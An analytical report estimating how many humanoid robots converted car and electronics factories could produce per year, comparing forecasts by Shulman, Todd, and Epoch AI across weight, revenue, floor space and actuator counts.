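# Converting car and electronics plants to robot production: how many robots, and how soon

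## What the conversion argument claims

Factories already use machines for much of their heavy and repetitive work. People still load the machines, fit parts, run cables, check quality, clear jams and make repairs. If AI systems came to match the best human thinkers, they could soon take over design, planning and supervision, since a developer can copy software at almost no cost. The manual jobs would still need people or robots. A small number of forecasts, most of them from 2023 onwards, estimate how long the world would need to build enough robots to do these jobs.

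Some forecasters expect a lag of only a few years between AI that can do human cognitive work and manufacturing that no longer needs human labor, because the factories that could build the robots already exist. Their conversion argument is that car and electronics plants could switch to making robots and produce hundreds of millions of them a year.

### Why robots would be the scarce thing

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, explains why robot production would lag behind AI. A developer that has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies at once on existing chips. A firm that has perfected a humanoid, a robot of roughly human size and shape, still needs metal, motors and assembly-line time to build each additional one, so Forethought expects years to pass before output reaches the millions. Robots' physical skills would probably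 also lag behind AI's skills at office work and research. Physical tasks vary more than those in AI research, and data about them costs more to gather, whereas office work already produces documents and meeting notes.

Human workers could fill the gap for a while. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how in June 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. An untrained worker wears a headset with a smartphone, and an AI system watches through the camera and talks the worker through each movement. Shulman argued that factory workers spend much of their paid time looking at things and deciding what to do, so an AI that did both would free a lot of labour for physical work. Forethought estimates that such AI-directed labour would raise output about tenfold: roughly 2x from better individual workers, 3x from better-run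 firms and 2x from office workers who move into manual jobs. These are loose guesses based on differences in pay and productivity. Even if they hold, the factories would still need human workers, whose number is fixed in the short run.

So the wait comes down to robots, and to their hands in particular. Shulman considered which parts of the human body a machine would have to replace. AI would supply abundant brains, and wheels can do much of what legs do. Hands are expensive, which he thought was partly because firms make them in very small runs, since no software is good enough to make a better hand worth buying. Good control software would remove that obstacle, and the limit would then be how fast hands could be manufactured.

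### The argument as a set of premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI can control robots, and direct human workers, well enough to do a factory's physical work.
2. The car and electronics industries have capacity comparable to what mass production of robots needs.
3. Their owners can switch the plants to robots in months or a few years.
4. Suppliers can deliver the parts at that scale.
5. So the lag is a few years.

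Everything below takes premise 1, that the AI is good enough, as given.

The remaining premises would affect the forecast in different ways if they proved wrong. If the car industry has half the useful capacity assumed, the world gets half as many robots, which might still be hundreds of millions a year. A shortage of a single component can cap output however much factory space is available, because a robot that needs thirty gearboxes does not work with twenty-nine. If plants prove hard to convert, the forecast has to rely instead on greenfield plants, built from scratch on empty sites, which have a different timetable.

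The list also omits a step. Even when robots are coming off the line quickly, somebody has to accumulate enough working ones and put them in the right places before manufacturing no longer needs people.

### Where it comes from

The argument in its present form seems to come from the same 2023 interview. Shulman told Patel that the industrial robot business makes hundreds of thousands of machines a year and takes in tens of billions of dollars, while carmakers build over 60 million cars and take in over two trillion. He estimated that if the car industry built the same mass of robots as it now builds of cars, it would produce a billion human-sized robots a year. He granted that high-end robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but he expected most of the wage bill to disappear, because most wages pay for skill and education, which AI would provide. On how quickly plants could convert, he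 cited the Second World War, when American industry switched to military production over several years without superhuman managers.

He also estimated that an industry ten times the size of today's car industry would make ten billion humanoids a year and still amount to only about a third of the present world economy. Once robots could build robots and the factories that make them, he thought their number could double in less than a year, and later in months. These estimates compare whole industries by mass and money, and don't consider how the individual machines in a car plant could be used to make robots.

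Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote up the idea as a short estimate, *How quickly could robots scale up?*, in January 2025. He begins with cost, because plant owners will convert only if buyers want robots in huge numbers. He assumes that a humanoid costs about $100,000, that perhaps 10,000 are made a year, and that cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, roughly as it did for solar energy. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about a tenth, or $10,000. He thinks a further tenfold fall is possible because a humanoid uses about 10% of the materials of a car, but he doubles the resulting $1,000 to $2,000 in case fine motor control stays hard to manufacture. At such prices a robot would cost well under a dollar an hour to run, and he guesses that demand could reach a billion a year.

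The result depends heavily on that 20%. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 5% per doubling, the same thousandfold increase would lower the price only to about $60,000, while at 40% it would lower it to about $600. At $60,000, a robot that works around the clock might still be cheaper than a worker in a rich country, but the market would be much narrower than the one Todd describes.

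Todd follows Shulman in estimating supply by weight. He assumes that a converted car industry would produce half its current tonnage as robots, which gives about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Without conversion, he calculates, output starting from 10,000 robots a year would have to double every year for 17 years to reach a billion. Todd acknowledges that he knows little about manufacturing and asks readers who know more to get in touch. He also mentions that a single input, such as a type of sensor, might hold up production.

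Three months later the idea appeared in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a widely read fictional scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives at the end of 2027. Governments then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and instructs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. A background note describes a plan to convert existing factories, as in the Second World War but faster, so that the first robots help to build better factories, which build better robots. The writers have since added that 2027 was their most likely year for such AI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

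A million a month is 12 million a year, a little over 1% of Todd's figure. The gap is partly due to timing, since *AI 2027* describes a point about a year into the conversion and Todd describes a finished one. The estimates also assume different amounts of help. *AI 2027* has superintelligence running the whole effort, while Todd's estimate for car plants assumes no such help. He separately guesses that superintelligence could speed up an industrial build-out by two to ten times. Shulman and Todd both discuss car plants. Electronics plants fall under the broader phrase "existing factories" and are a natural addition, since they already handle small motors, circuit boards, cameras and batteries in bulk.

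### How many robots there are now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same total. Among other market researchers, Omdia counted just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), and IDC counted nearly 18,000, according to Tarre (2026) in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*.

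Output has grown fast since. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the lowest count for the first half of 2026, about 19,100 robots shipped. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports an IDC figure of nearly 25,000.

China's industry ministry gives larger numbers. Wei Wei, a director general there, told a press conference in October 2026 that Chinese production had passed 40,000 by the end of June and would pass 100,000 within the year, according to Zhang's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) treats the 40,000 as six months' output. Zhang's wording could also mean a running total, which would roughly match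 the market researchers' combined counts for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The 100,000 is harder to reconcile with their counts. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 worldwide from January to September 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report from December. Counterpoint's own forecast of a little over 50,000 for the year looks more likely, unless the ministry includes unsold machines or uses a wider definition of a humanoid.

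Going from 16,000 to 50,000 humanoids in a year means doubling about every seven months. Denain and Rivière call this pace probably anomalous, partly because the base is tiny and partly because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The 2026 figures support them. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the collection of training data took over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%. Factories and warehouses together received about 4,000 robots, and as of December, according to IT之家, Counterpoint still described such uses as proof of concept.

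Other kinds of robot are far more common than humanoids. Denain and Rivière count about 570,000 robotic arms and some 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, built in 2025. An arm bolted to the floor does one prepared job very well but cannot move to the next machine and clear a jam. Most of these estimates count humanoids because a humanoid could take a person's place in a workplace laid out for people, although Forethought expects designers to drop the human shape where another one works better.

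Growing from 50,000 robots a year to a billion means multiplying output by 20,000, or a bit over fourteen doublings. That takes between eight and nine years if output doubles every seven months, and about fourteen if it doubles every year. The conversion argument is appealing because the robot industry would skip most of this growth by taking over the car industry's plants.

### What is in a humanoid, and what a car plant does

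How much of a car plant a robot maker could use depends on how alike cars and robots are. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*, an account of Chinese robot factories, describes a humanoid's body as made of aluminium alloy, steel and composite parts. The robot also carries a battery, a computer, cameras and a lot of wiring, all of which other industries already buy in very large quantities.

The joints are the unusual part, and each one needs an actuator, the unit that moves it. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a precision gearbox called a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy leg. A sensor called an encoder measures the joint's angle, and in many designs a torque sensor measures the load. A controller compares both with the intended movement and continuously corrects the motor. Where a limb needs a strong push in a straight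 line, designers can use a roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by rollers, to turn the motor's rotation into that push.

A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, by Denain and Rivière's count. Planetary gearboxes go into load-bearing joints such as the thighs, cycloidal ones into the elbows, and flat, compact strain wave gears into tight spaces such as the wrists. Denain and Rivière's reference design is fairly basic and has no very dexterous hands. They report that Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has around 50 actuators in each hand, so a pair would add about a hundred small joints to a body that otherwise has a few dozen. They doubt that this matters much at first, since warehouse work and light manufacturing do not need full dexterity and good software has often made up for simple grippers. That seems right for the first few million robots, but less clearly for the end state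 in the conversion argument, in which robots do all the factory jobs, including the fiddly ones that people do now because machines can't.

In a car plant's press shop, heavy presses stamp sheet metal into body panels, using steel dies cut for one model. In the body shop, robot arms weld the panels into a shell. The paint shop cleans the shell, dips it against rust, sprays it and bakes it. On the final assembly line, mostly by hand, workers fit the engine or the battery and motor, then the wiring, dashboard, seats, glass and wheels.

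A humanoid has no large welded shell, so the presses, dies, welding stations and paint line would be little used. The building, power supply, loading docks and assembly line carry over, as does a workforce used to shifts and quality checks. Denain and Rivière judge car assembly to be mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other factory work is. This supports the claim that plants can be converted, but mainly for final assembly.

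Carmakers buy much of what workers bolt on at that stage from tiers of suppliers: firms that sell to them directly, firms that sell to those firms, and so on. A reader who commented on Todd's post made this dependence on suppliers the main objection. The commenter pointed to Wolfsburg, Volkswagen's home town, as a place to see how makers of motors, pumps, seats, gauges and drive trains surround a big car plant, with another ring of firms beyond them. The commenter argued that problems with parts supply stop production far more often than problems in the assembly hall, that robots need much tighter tolerances than cars, and that each finished robot would need calibrating. They expected conversion to take 20 years.

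The comment doesn't explain how it arrived at 20 years, and it credits a robot with 240 independent movements, more than twice what even two 50-actuator hands would give. The description of the suppliers is harder to dismiss. The difficult parts of a humanoid are its motors, gears and sensors, and carmakers largely buy in parts of that kind. A robot maker that took over every car assembly hall in the world would get the assembly lines but would still need a source of joints.

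### Robots built per year and robots at work

Two quantities get mixed up easily here. The production rate is the number of robots built in a year. The stock is the number in working use at one moment, and it is the stock that does the work. If output holds steady and each robot lasts a fixed time, the stock settles at

stock = yearly output × working life.

In his cost estimate, Todd assumes that a robot working day and night lasts three years. At a billion robots a year, the stock would therefore level off at about three billion, because all new robots would then replace worn-out ones. A robot working all 168 hours of the week puts in about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week. Three billion robots would therefore match the hours of about twelve billion full-time workers if they worked at human speed and were never idle, though they would be idle some of the time.

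The stock of robots also lags while output is still growing. Suppose output doubles every year and has just reached a billion robots a year. The robots under three years old are this year's billion, last year's 500 million and 250 million from the year before. That makes 1.75 billion robots at work, well short of the three billion that three years at the current rate would produce.

The number of robots in use depends as much on how long they last as on how many are built each year. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had more than two million running, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in HuffPost Greece, so its stock was around seven times the year's installations. At a billion humanoids a year, the stock would reach ten billion if each lasted ten years, but only a billion if their finger gears wore out after one. *AI 2027* describes output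 of a million robots a month. With Todd's figure of a three-year working life, that would give a stock of 36 million if output stayed constant, though in the scenario it keeps rising.

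## Turning car output into robot output

Shulman and Todd both get a billion robots a year by converting car output to robots by weight, but they start from very different numbers of cars, so their agreement is partly coincidence.

### The sum by weight

Todd takes world output as 90 million vehicles a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. At 80 kg per humanoid, that tonnage would make about 1.69 billion robots. He then assumes that converted plants would deliver half their former output by weight. This share is the conversion efficiency, and at 50% it leaves about 840 million robots, which he rounds to a billion:

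robots per year = vehicles × vehicle weight × conversion efficiency ÷ robot weight

= 90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 0.84 billion

Shulman gave Patel a count of over 60 million cars but no weights. At 1,500 kg per car, 60 million cars come to 90 billion kg, enough for his billion robots to weigh 90 kg each if no mass were lost in the conversion. Todd assumes a 50% loss, but his larger car count roughly offsets it. Starting from 60 million cars, he would have got about 560 million robots.

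Shulman was probably counting only passenger cars, and Todd all vehicles. *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, from OICA, the carmakers' international association, puts 2025 production at 96.4 million, including vans, trucks and buses. According to *Global car production grew by 4% in 2025*, a report on OICA's figures by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, 50.2 million of the 68.7 million vehicles made in the first nine months were passenger cars. The same share of the full year would be about 70 million, which is close to Shulman's figure, while Todd's is close to the total for all vehicles. The wider count makes more sense here, since van plants could convert too. Using the 2025 total raises Todd's answer to about 900 million. Heavy trucks, about 4% of vehicles, would add nearly a fifth to the tonnage if they average eight tonnes.

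Some of the inputs matter much more than others:

| Change to Todd's inputs | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| None | 840 million |
| Vehicles weigh 1,200 kg, or 2,000 kg | 680 million, or 1.1 billion |
| Robots weigh 100 kg, or 60 kg | 680 million, or 1.1 billion |
| Conversion efficiency is 25%, or 100% | 420 million, or 1.7 billion |
| Half of the plants convert, or a tenth | 420 million, or 84 million |
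| 1,200 kg vehicles, 100 kg robots, 25% efficiency, half of the plants | 135 million |

The weights of cars and robots can be measured, so those two inputs are uncertain by perhaps a third. The conversion efficiency and the share of plants that convert could each be off by several times. Todd doesn't derive his 50% conversion efficiency, which has to account for how many of a plant's machines are still useful, how much more work a kilogram of robot takes than a kilogram of car, and how much of the suppliers' output carries over.

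Tesla's plans for its factory in Fremont, California, allow a rough check of Todd's estimate of 9.4 robots per car. In January 2026 the company said it could build a million Optimus humanoids a year there by repurposing space, according to Fortune (2026). That space is from the Model S and Model X, whose line could build 100,000 cars a year, according to Digital Today (2026). The plan therefore implies ten robots for each car of capacity, close to Todd's estimate, and a conversion efficiency of 53% at the weights he uses. Both models weigh over two tonnes, more than the car in his calculation, and using their actual weights would lower the efficiency to below 40%.

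That is surprisingly good agreement, but the million is a target. Manufacturing Dive quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, calling it a long-term goal. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives an annual capacity for each car line in full production, but lists the Optimus lines only as under construction. Tesla is also reusing very little from car production. It planned to dismantle the old line, Digital Today reports, and Musk said that Optimus has "a completely new supply chain", according to Fintool. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore a forecast of how many robots Tesla can build in the space of a car line. It is weak evidence that half the car industry's tonnage, most of which comes from suppliers, could turn into robots.

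### Where weight misleads

Much of a car's weight is pressed steel, which is quick to shape. A press that stamps a 10 kg panel every ten seconds shapes 3,600 kg of steel an hour, while a grinding machine that spends five minutes on a 100-gram gear finishes 1.2 kg an hour. These are round numbers for illustration, but they show how much machine time per kilogram can vary. A humanoid has a lot of gears, motors and wiring for its weight, and hardly any large panels.

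Todd also posted his estimate on the forum LessWrong, as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, and several commenters raised versions of this problem. One said that a robot has more different motors and joints than a car, so an estimate based on weight needs a large adjustment. Another pointed out that a humanoid has to balance, which pushes designers towards lighter and more expensive materials. This commenter suggested assuming that a kilogram of robot takes twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, with some of the weight taking about the same amount and a small part taking ten times as much.

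Todd agreed that he should have included the factor of two, which cuts his figure to about 420 million. He said this probably doesn't change the conclusion, since he was only estimating to the nearest power of ten. He also said that many robots will weigh less than 100 kg, and that he had heard lighter parts are easier to work with.

A factor of two may be too low, even on the commenter's own terms. If a fraction f of the robot's mass takes ten times as much processing per kilogram as a car and the rest takes the same, the average is 1 + 9f. That equals two when f is one ninth, or about 9 kg of an 80 kg robot, and the joints probably weigh more than that. If an 80 kg humanoid has 30 actuators averaging a kilogram each, f is 0.375 and the average is about 4.4, which would reduce Todd's figure to about 190 million. Both the actuator weight and the tenfold difference in processing are guesses.

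Some commenters thought the difference was smaller. One argued that cars and humanoids share basic components (batteries, chips, electric motors, sensors) with similar tolerances, and that a humanoid plant could do without the gigapress, a huge and very expensive machine that some carmakers use to cast large sections of the body. Denain and Rivière partly agree, noting that precision reducers need no clean room, though makers must hold their tolerances to micrometres. Carmakers already work that finely on some parts, such as fuel injectors. But a humanoid needs such precision in a couple of dozen places, and each joint has to keep it while the robot lifts, twists and bumps into things.

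Another commenter offered the rule of thumb that most manufacturing processes run N times faster when they are N times smaller, which supports the weight comparison. A part a quarter as long in every direction weighs 1/64 as much. By the rule, a machine scaled down the same way makes four of these parts in the time the big machine takes to make one big part, so it processes 1/16 of the weight. But it also takes up only 1/16 of the floor, so sixteen small machines fit in the space of one big one and together match its output by weight. A car plant could therefore in principle keep its output by weight, but only if the owner replaced the big machines with sixteen times as many small ones, which amounts to building a new factory inside the old building. The rule also fails for assembly by hand, since a worker takes about as long to drive a small screw as a large one.

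### People will still want cars

A commenter in the same thread objected that not every car plant would convert, because people would keep wanting cars and would want them more if fewer were made. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still give half a billion robots a year.

Demand for cars is not fading. OICA reports that sales rose 4.7% in 2025, to 99.8 million vehicles. As plants converted, car prices would rise, the remaining car plants would earn more, and their owners would have less reason to switch. Conversion would stop short of 100%, and nobody in the thread tries to estimate the share.

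Spare capacity weakens the objection. Before Tesla gave up the Model S and X, it was selling about 30,000 of them a year from a line built for 100,000, so it lost few sales by converting the line. Tesla also sold 1.59 million of its Model 3 and Model Y in 2025, according to Fintool, while the company's own update puts installed capacity for them at over 2.1 million, so about a quarter of that capacity was idle. If the same share were idle across the industry, carmakers could convert capacity for about 32 million vehicles a year without losing sales. By Todd's original calculation, that would make 300 million robots a year. This estimate extrapolates from one company, and a quarter may be too high or too low for the industry as a whole.

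Todd answers each objection separately, and he is right each time that a factor of two doesn't change the order of magnitude. But the factors multiply. If robots need twice the processing and only half the plants are used, output falls from 840 million robots to 210 million. If they need 4.4 times the processing, half the plants would make about 96 million.

### The same industry by revenue

If the car industry's two trillion dollars a year were spent on robots instead, it would buy 40 million a year at $50,000 each, the price Shulman gave for some of the nicer industrial robots. At Todd's prices for scaled-up production, it would buy 200 million at $10,000 or a billion at $2,000.

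The billion-robot figure assumes that robots cost about as little per kilogram as cars. Revenue of $2 trillion on 60 million cars is about $33,000 per car, or $22 per kilogram. An 80 kg humanoid at $50,000 costs $625 per kilogram, 28 times as much, and at $10,000 it costs $125 per kilogram. The robot would have to cost about $1,800 to match a car's cost per kilogram, and the revenue and weight estimates agree only at that price. Shulman described a much smaller gap, perhaps because he had in mind factory arms, which can weigh several hundred kilograms.

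The price is itself a result of how many robots the industry makes. Written as a formula, Todd's cost curve is

price = $100,000 × (robots per year ÷ 10,000)^−0.32

where the exponent is −0.32 because 2^−0.32 is 0.8, a 20% fall per doubling. Multiplying this price by the number of robots and setting the result equal to two trillion dollars gives about 740 million robots a year at $2,700 each. That is close to Todd's answer by weight, and it comes from different inputs. It is also very sensitive. If costs fall 15% per doubling, the same money buys about 205 million robots at $9,800. At 10% it buys 78 million at $26,000. Both rates lie well inside the range Todd quotes for other industries.

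Revenue is an imperfect measure of capacity, however, because part of it is profit. In the LessWrong thread, Todd says he expects profit margins of 90% to 99% at first. If scarcity let manufacturers charge $50,000 for a robot that cost $5,000 to make, $2 trillion of sales would use only $200 billion worth of labour, parts and machine time. Buyers might also spend far more on robots than they now spend on cars if each robot replaced a worker. The estimate is more useful if it uses production cost instead of price, because it then shows how many robots the resources now going into cars could make.

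### By floor space

Denain and Rivière compare cars and humanoids by factory output per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, and Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory would make about 0.09 humanoids. Making 90 million cars a year therefore takes about 900 million square feet. The same area could make about 80 million humanoids a year, which is a tenth of Todd's figure and slightly less than one robot per car.

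The car figure seems about right. Denain and Rivière equate 110 million square feet with about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, or 5.5 million square feet each. Tesla's update lists an installed capacity of over 375,000 vehicles for the Texas site, which is about 0.07 vehicles per square foot, and Tesla also uses the site for other work.

The humanoid figure is much less certain because it rests on one small plant's production target. Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse robots, opened the plant, RoboFab, in Salem, Oregon. Agility's *Announcing RoboFab, World's First Factory for Humanoid Robots* describes a 70,000-square-foot building that would employ over 500 people and make hundreds of robots in its first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year. Ten thousand robots a year would be 0.14 per square foot. Denain and Rivière assume that the target is somewhat overstated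 and that RoboFab will reach 60% of it, or 6,000 robots a year, which gives the 0.09 per square foot.

They estimate its present output at 150 to 500 robots a year. At that density, all the world's car plants would make between two and six million humanoids. The forecast of 80 million therefore already includes at least a twelvefold increase in the plant's output.

Other makers have aimed higher. The Californian company 1X builds its household robot, NEO, in a 58,000-square-foot plant, according to Developments Today's *Humanoid robotics moves from demos toward factory output*. Humanoid Guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise* reports that the company plans to make 10,000 a year. If they all come from that building, it would make 0.17 robots per square foot a year. At that density, the car industry's floor space would produce 155 million robots a year.

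Tesla's targets are much higher. At 0.1 cars per square foot, a line for 100,000 cars takes up about a million square feet, so building a million robots there would mean one per square foot, eleven times the density Denain and Rivière use. Tesla is also preparing a line at its Texas factory for a long-term capacity of ten million robots a year, according to Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots*. Denain and Rivière think ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories of that size. Tesla's targets are probably somewhat unrealistic, and a first-generation plant in Oregon is probably an imperfect guide to mature production.

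A robot weighs a twentieth as much as a car but needs as much floor space, because the area a product needs depends on how long each unit stays in the plant as well as how much space it occupies. At 0.09 robots per square foot per year, each robot uses the equivalent of 11 square feet for a whole year. If one robot, with its share of benches, aisles and parts racks, occupies 200 square feet, it must spend about 20 days in the building. At Tesla's target density, it would have to leave in less than two days.

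Testing takes up some of that time. Figure, another American humanoid maker, describes more than 50 inspection points during assembly and over 80 functional tests on each finished robot. The robots then squat, do shoulder presses and jog for thousands of cycles, so that early failures show up in the factory. A little over 80% pass the end-of-line tests on the first try, and technicians recheck the rest. Car plants also test every car, but they have decades of practice and find far fewer unexpected faults.

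These times can fall quickly. Figure went from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It had delivered only about 350 robots of that model by then, so it had shown that it could reach this pace, but not that it could hold it for a year. Still, the 24-fold gain suggests that the density of today's robot plants reflects how new they are more than any physical limit.

RoboFab's plan implies about 20 robots per worker per year, so Todd's 840 million robots would need 42 million workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to make many more robots per worker, and assume 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff for ten million robots a year. At those ratios, 840 million robots would need between three and ten million workers.

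### By joints

Actuators are the part of a humanoid robot that differs most from a car, but a humanoid has about as many of them as a car has electric motors. EV Engineering & Infrastructure, a trade publication, counts around 40 motors in a medium-class car, excluding those that drive the wheels, and up to twice as many in premium cars. Clemson University's *Electric Motors in Automobiles* gives about 25 for a typical car and over 100 for some luxury ones. Figure made over 9,000 actuators while delivering its 350 robots, or about 26 per robot, though some may be spares. Figure's earlier announcement, *BotQ*, equated 100,000 robots with three million actuators, or 30 per robot.

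Basic humanoid robots have about as many motors as a car, so the commenter who said that a robot has more was wrong about those models. Ninety million cars with 25 to 40 motors each contain between 2.3 and 3.6 billion motors. At 30 per humanoid, that is enough for 75 to 120 million robots a year, again about one per car. A robot with very dexterous hands, such as Tesla's with 50 actuators each, has about 130 motors, so the same supply would be enough for only 17 to 28 million robots.

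However, most of these car motors would make poor robot joints. They run fans and pumps, or push a window up until it stops. A robot's elbow has to hold a load still, reverse direction all day and stop within a fraction of a degree. The closest car part is probably the power steering unit, in which a motor drives a gear while a sensor measures the turning force. One unit per vehicle would make 90 million, enough for three million robots.

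The motors that drive electric cars are strong and precisely controlled, but there are fewer of them. The IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* reports that makers built almost 22 million electric cars in 2025. Assuming one drive motor per car, replacing each with one joint motor would supply only about 700,000 robots. But a drive motor is far larger than a joint motor, so a factory could presumably wind many joint motors in place of each drive motor. Ten joint motors per drive motor would be enough for seven million robots, and a hundred would be enough for 73 million. The actual ratio depends on how much of the winding equipment can handle small motors.

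Gears are harder to count. A petrol car with an automatic gearbox has several planetary gear sets and a differential, while an electric car usually has a single reduction gear and a differential. If the average is five gear sets per vehicle, which is a guess, 90 million vehicles would have enough for 15 million humanoids. Cars can tolerate a little play between gear teeth, but the same play in a robot's shoulder would move the hand by a visible amount. Robot makers therefore need purpose-made precision reducers, and current world output would cover only about half a million humanoids a year.

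### Why the answers differ

The table compares the estimates. The fourth column gives the number of robots for each vehicle the industry stops making. "Own arithmetic" marks a figure calculated for this report, not taken from a source.

| Measure | Main assumption | Robots a year | Robots per vehicle given up | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 million cars, no loss | 1 billion | 17 | Shulman, to Patel |
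| Weight | 90 million vehicles, 50% efficiency | 840 million | 9.4 | Todd |
| Weight | As above, with twice the processing | 420 million | 4.7 | Own arithmetic, from Todd's reply |
| Weight | As above, with half of the plants | 210 million | 4.7 | Own arithmetic, from Todd's replies |
| Revenue | $50,000 per robot | 40 million | 0.7 | Own arithmetic, from Shulman's figures |
| Revenue | $10,000 per robot | 200 million | 3.3 | Own arithmetic, with Todd's price |
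| Revenue | $2,000 per robot | 1 billion | 17 | Own arithmetic, with Todd's price |
| Floor space | RoboFab at 60% of its target | 80 million | 0.9 | Own arithmetic, from Denain and Rivière |
| Floor space | RoboFab at its present output | 2–6 million | 0.02–0.07 | Own arithmetic, from Denain and Rivière |
| Floor space | Tesla's target for Fremont | 900 million | 10 | Own arithmetic, from Digital Today and Fortune |
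| Joints | Every small car motor, 30 per robot | 75–120 million | 0.8–1.3 | Own arithmetic, from motor counts |
| Joints | Every small car motor, 130 per robot | 17–28 million | 0.2–0.3 | Own arithmetic, from motor counts |
| Joints | Steering motors only, 30 per robot | 3 million | 0.03 | Own arithmetic |

Apart from the smallest figures, most results are either near one robot per vehicle or between about three and seventeen. The higher results, which include Tesla's Fremont target, are for a mature product. Making a billion robots from the car industry's tonnage or revenue would require robots to cost about as much per kilogram as cars do, after years of simplifying the design and speeding up the lines. The results near one are for robots roughly as companies make them now or expect to make them soon, with today's prices, testing times and parts counts.

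The roughly tenfold gap between the groups therefore comes mostly from a forecast of how much less work each robot will take once the industry has practice. On Todd's cost curve, a tenfold fall needs ten doublings of output. Starting from the roughly 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expected for 2026, ten doublings would bring output to about 50 million a year. If floor space and machine time per robot fall in line with cost, the industry would reach the car-to-robot conversion rate in Todd's calculation only after it was already making tens of millions of robots a year.

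For plants that convert early, about one robot per car looks like the better guide. At that rate, half the world's car capacity would make around 40 million humanoids a year, well short of the hundreds of millions in the conversion argument. Output could reach that level later without more conversions if manufacturers learned to make five or ten times as many robots on each line. Superhuman engineers might speed up that learning a great deal, since much of it is finding out why a robot failed its test and changing the design. These estimates leave out the electronics industry, whose workers and machines already assemble small, dense products in much larger numbers than cars.

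## What consumer-electronics plants could add

Consumer-electronics plants produce a tiny fraction of the weight that car plants do. Phone makers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, which at 0.2 kg each weigh 240 million kg. That is the weight of 160,000 cars, less than one day of world car production. By Todd's method, the same mass would make three million humanoids a year with no loss, or 1.5 million at his 50% conversion efficiency. Adding 200 million laptops at 1.5 kg each would more than double the total weight, to 0.4% of car tonnage.

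Electronics matters to the conversion argument because the industry makes complicated products in very large numbers and changes them often. Factories build more than a billion phones a year, each with a battery, several cameras, motion sensors, radios and a dense circuit board in a thin case. Denain and Rivière estimate that each year the world makes 7 billion cameras and 31 billion MEMS sensors, the tiny chips that detect movement, pressure or sound. They calculate that a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras, or fewer than seven each. At that rate, a hundred million humanoids would need less than a tenth of today's output, and a billion could need nearly all of it.

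### Yearly product changes

Phone companies replace their leading models about once a year, and each time their assemblers have to rearrange lines, hire and train workers, and reach full output within months. Much of the assembly is still done by hand, so a large part of each changeover is teaching people new movements, which AI-directed labour should speed up. Some machines can be adapted too. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026), Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Apple's iPhones, reprogrammed robots that had fitted home buttons on older models so that they could install microchips.

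AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese humanoid maker, describes the industry less favorably, citing rigid production lines and lengthy reconfiguration. The complaint appears in an announcement that its robots now load tablets into test fixtures at Longcheer, which builds phones and tablets for other brands, after four months of integration work. AGIBOT sells robots as the solution, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But its complaint is about conventional automated equipment, which suggests that a phone plant's flexibility comes mostly from its workers.

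A yearly model change is also a small step, since the new phone has nearly the same size, weight and parts as the old one. A humanoid weighs about 400 times as much as a phone. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* (2026), a Vietnamese report, describes a plant that the robot maker UBTECH opened in Liuzhou, China, in September 2026. Each humanoid there takes more than 2,000 screws in about 50 sizes, which one worker would need about five and a half hours to drive at ten seconds a screw. It is then tested continuously under load for over four hours.

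### Which robot parts these plants could make

Sensor modules and circuit boards would be the easiest robot parts for electronics plants to make. A robot's head contains cameras, microphones and a computer, which phone plants already assemble and test. Battery packs would be nearly as easy, because electronics firms routinely join small cells with a protection circuit in a tight space. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at 2 billion kWh a year. If a humanoid carries 2 kWh, a hundred million humanoids would need a tenth of that output, though most of it now goes into cars and power storage.

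Hands are the most valuable part that electronics plants could take on, since Shulman expected them to limit output. They need many small motors, fine wiring and touch sensors in little space. Phones also contain small motors, one for vibration and usually one or more that shift the camera lens to focus. These would be too weak for hands, because moving a lens by a fraction of a millimetre takes almost no force, but the equipment that winds their tiny coils and places their tiny magnets might be useful for making hand motors. At three motors per phone, which is a guess, the industry makes 3.6 billion a year. That is as many as 36 million robots would need if each had a pair of Tesla's 50-actuator hands.

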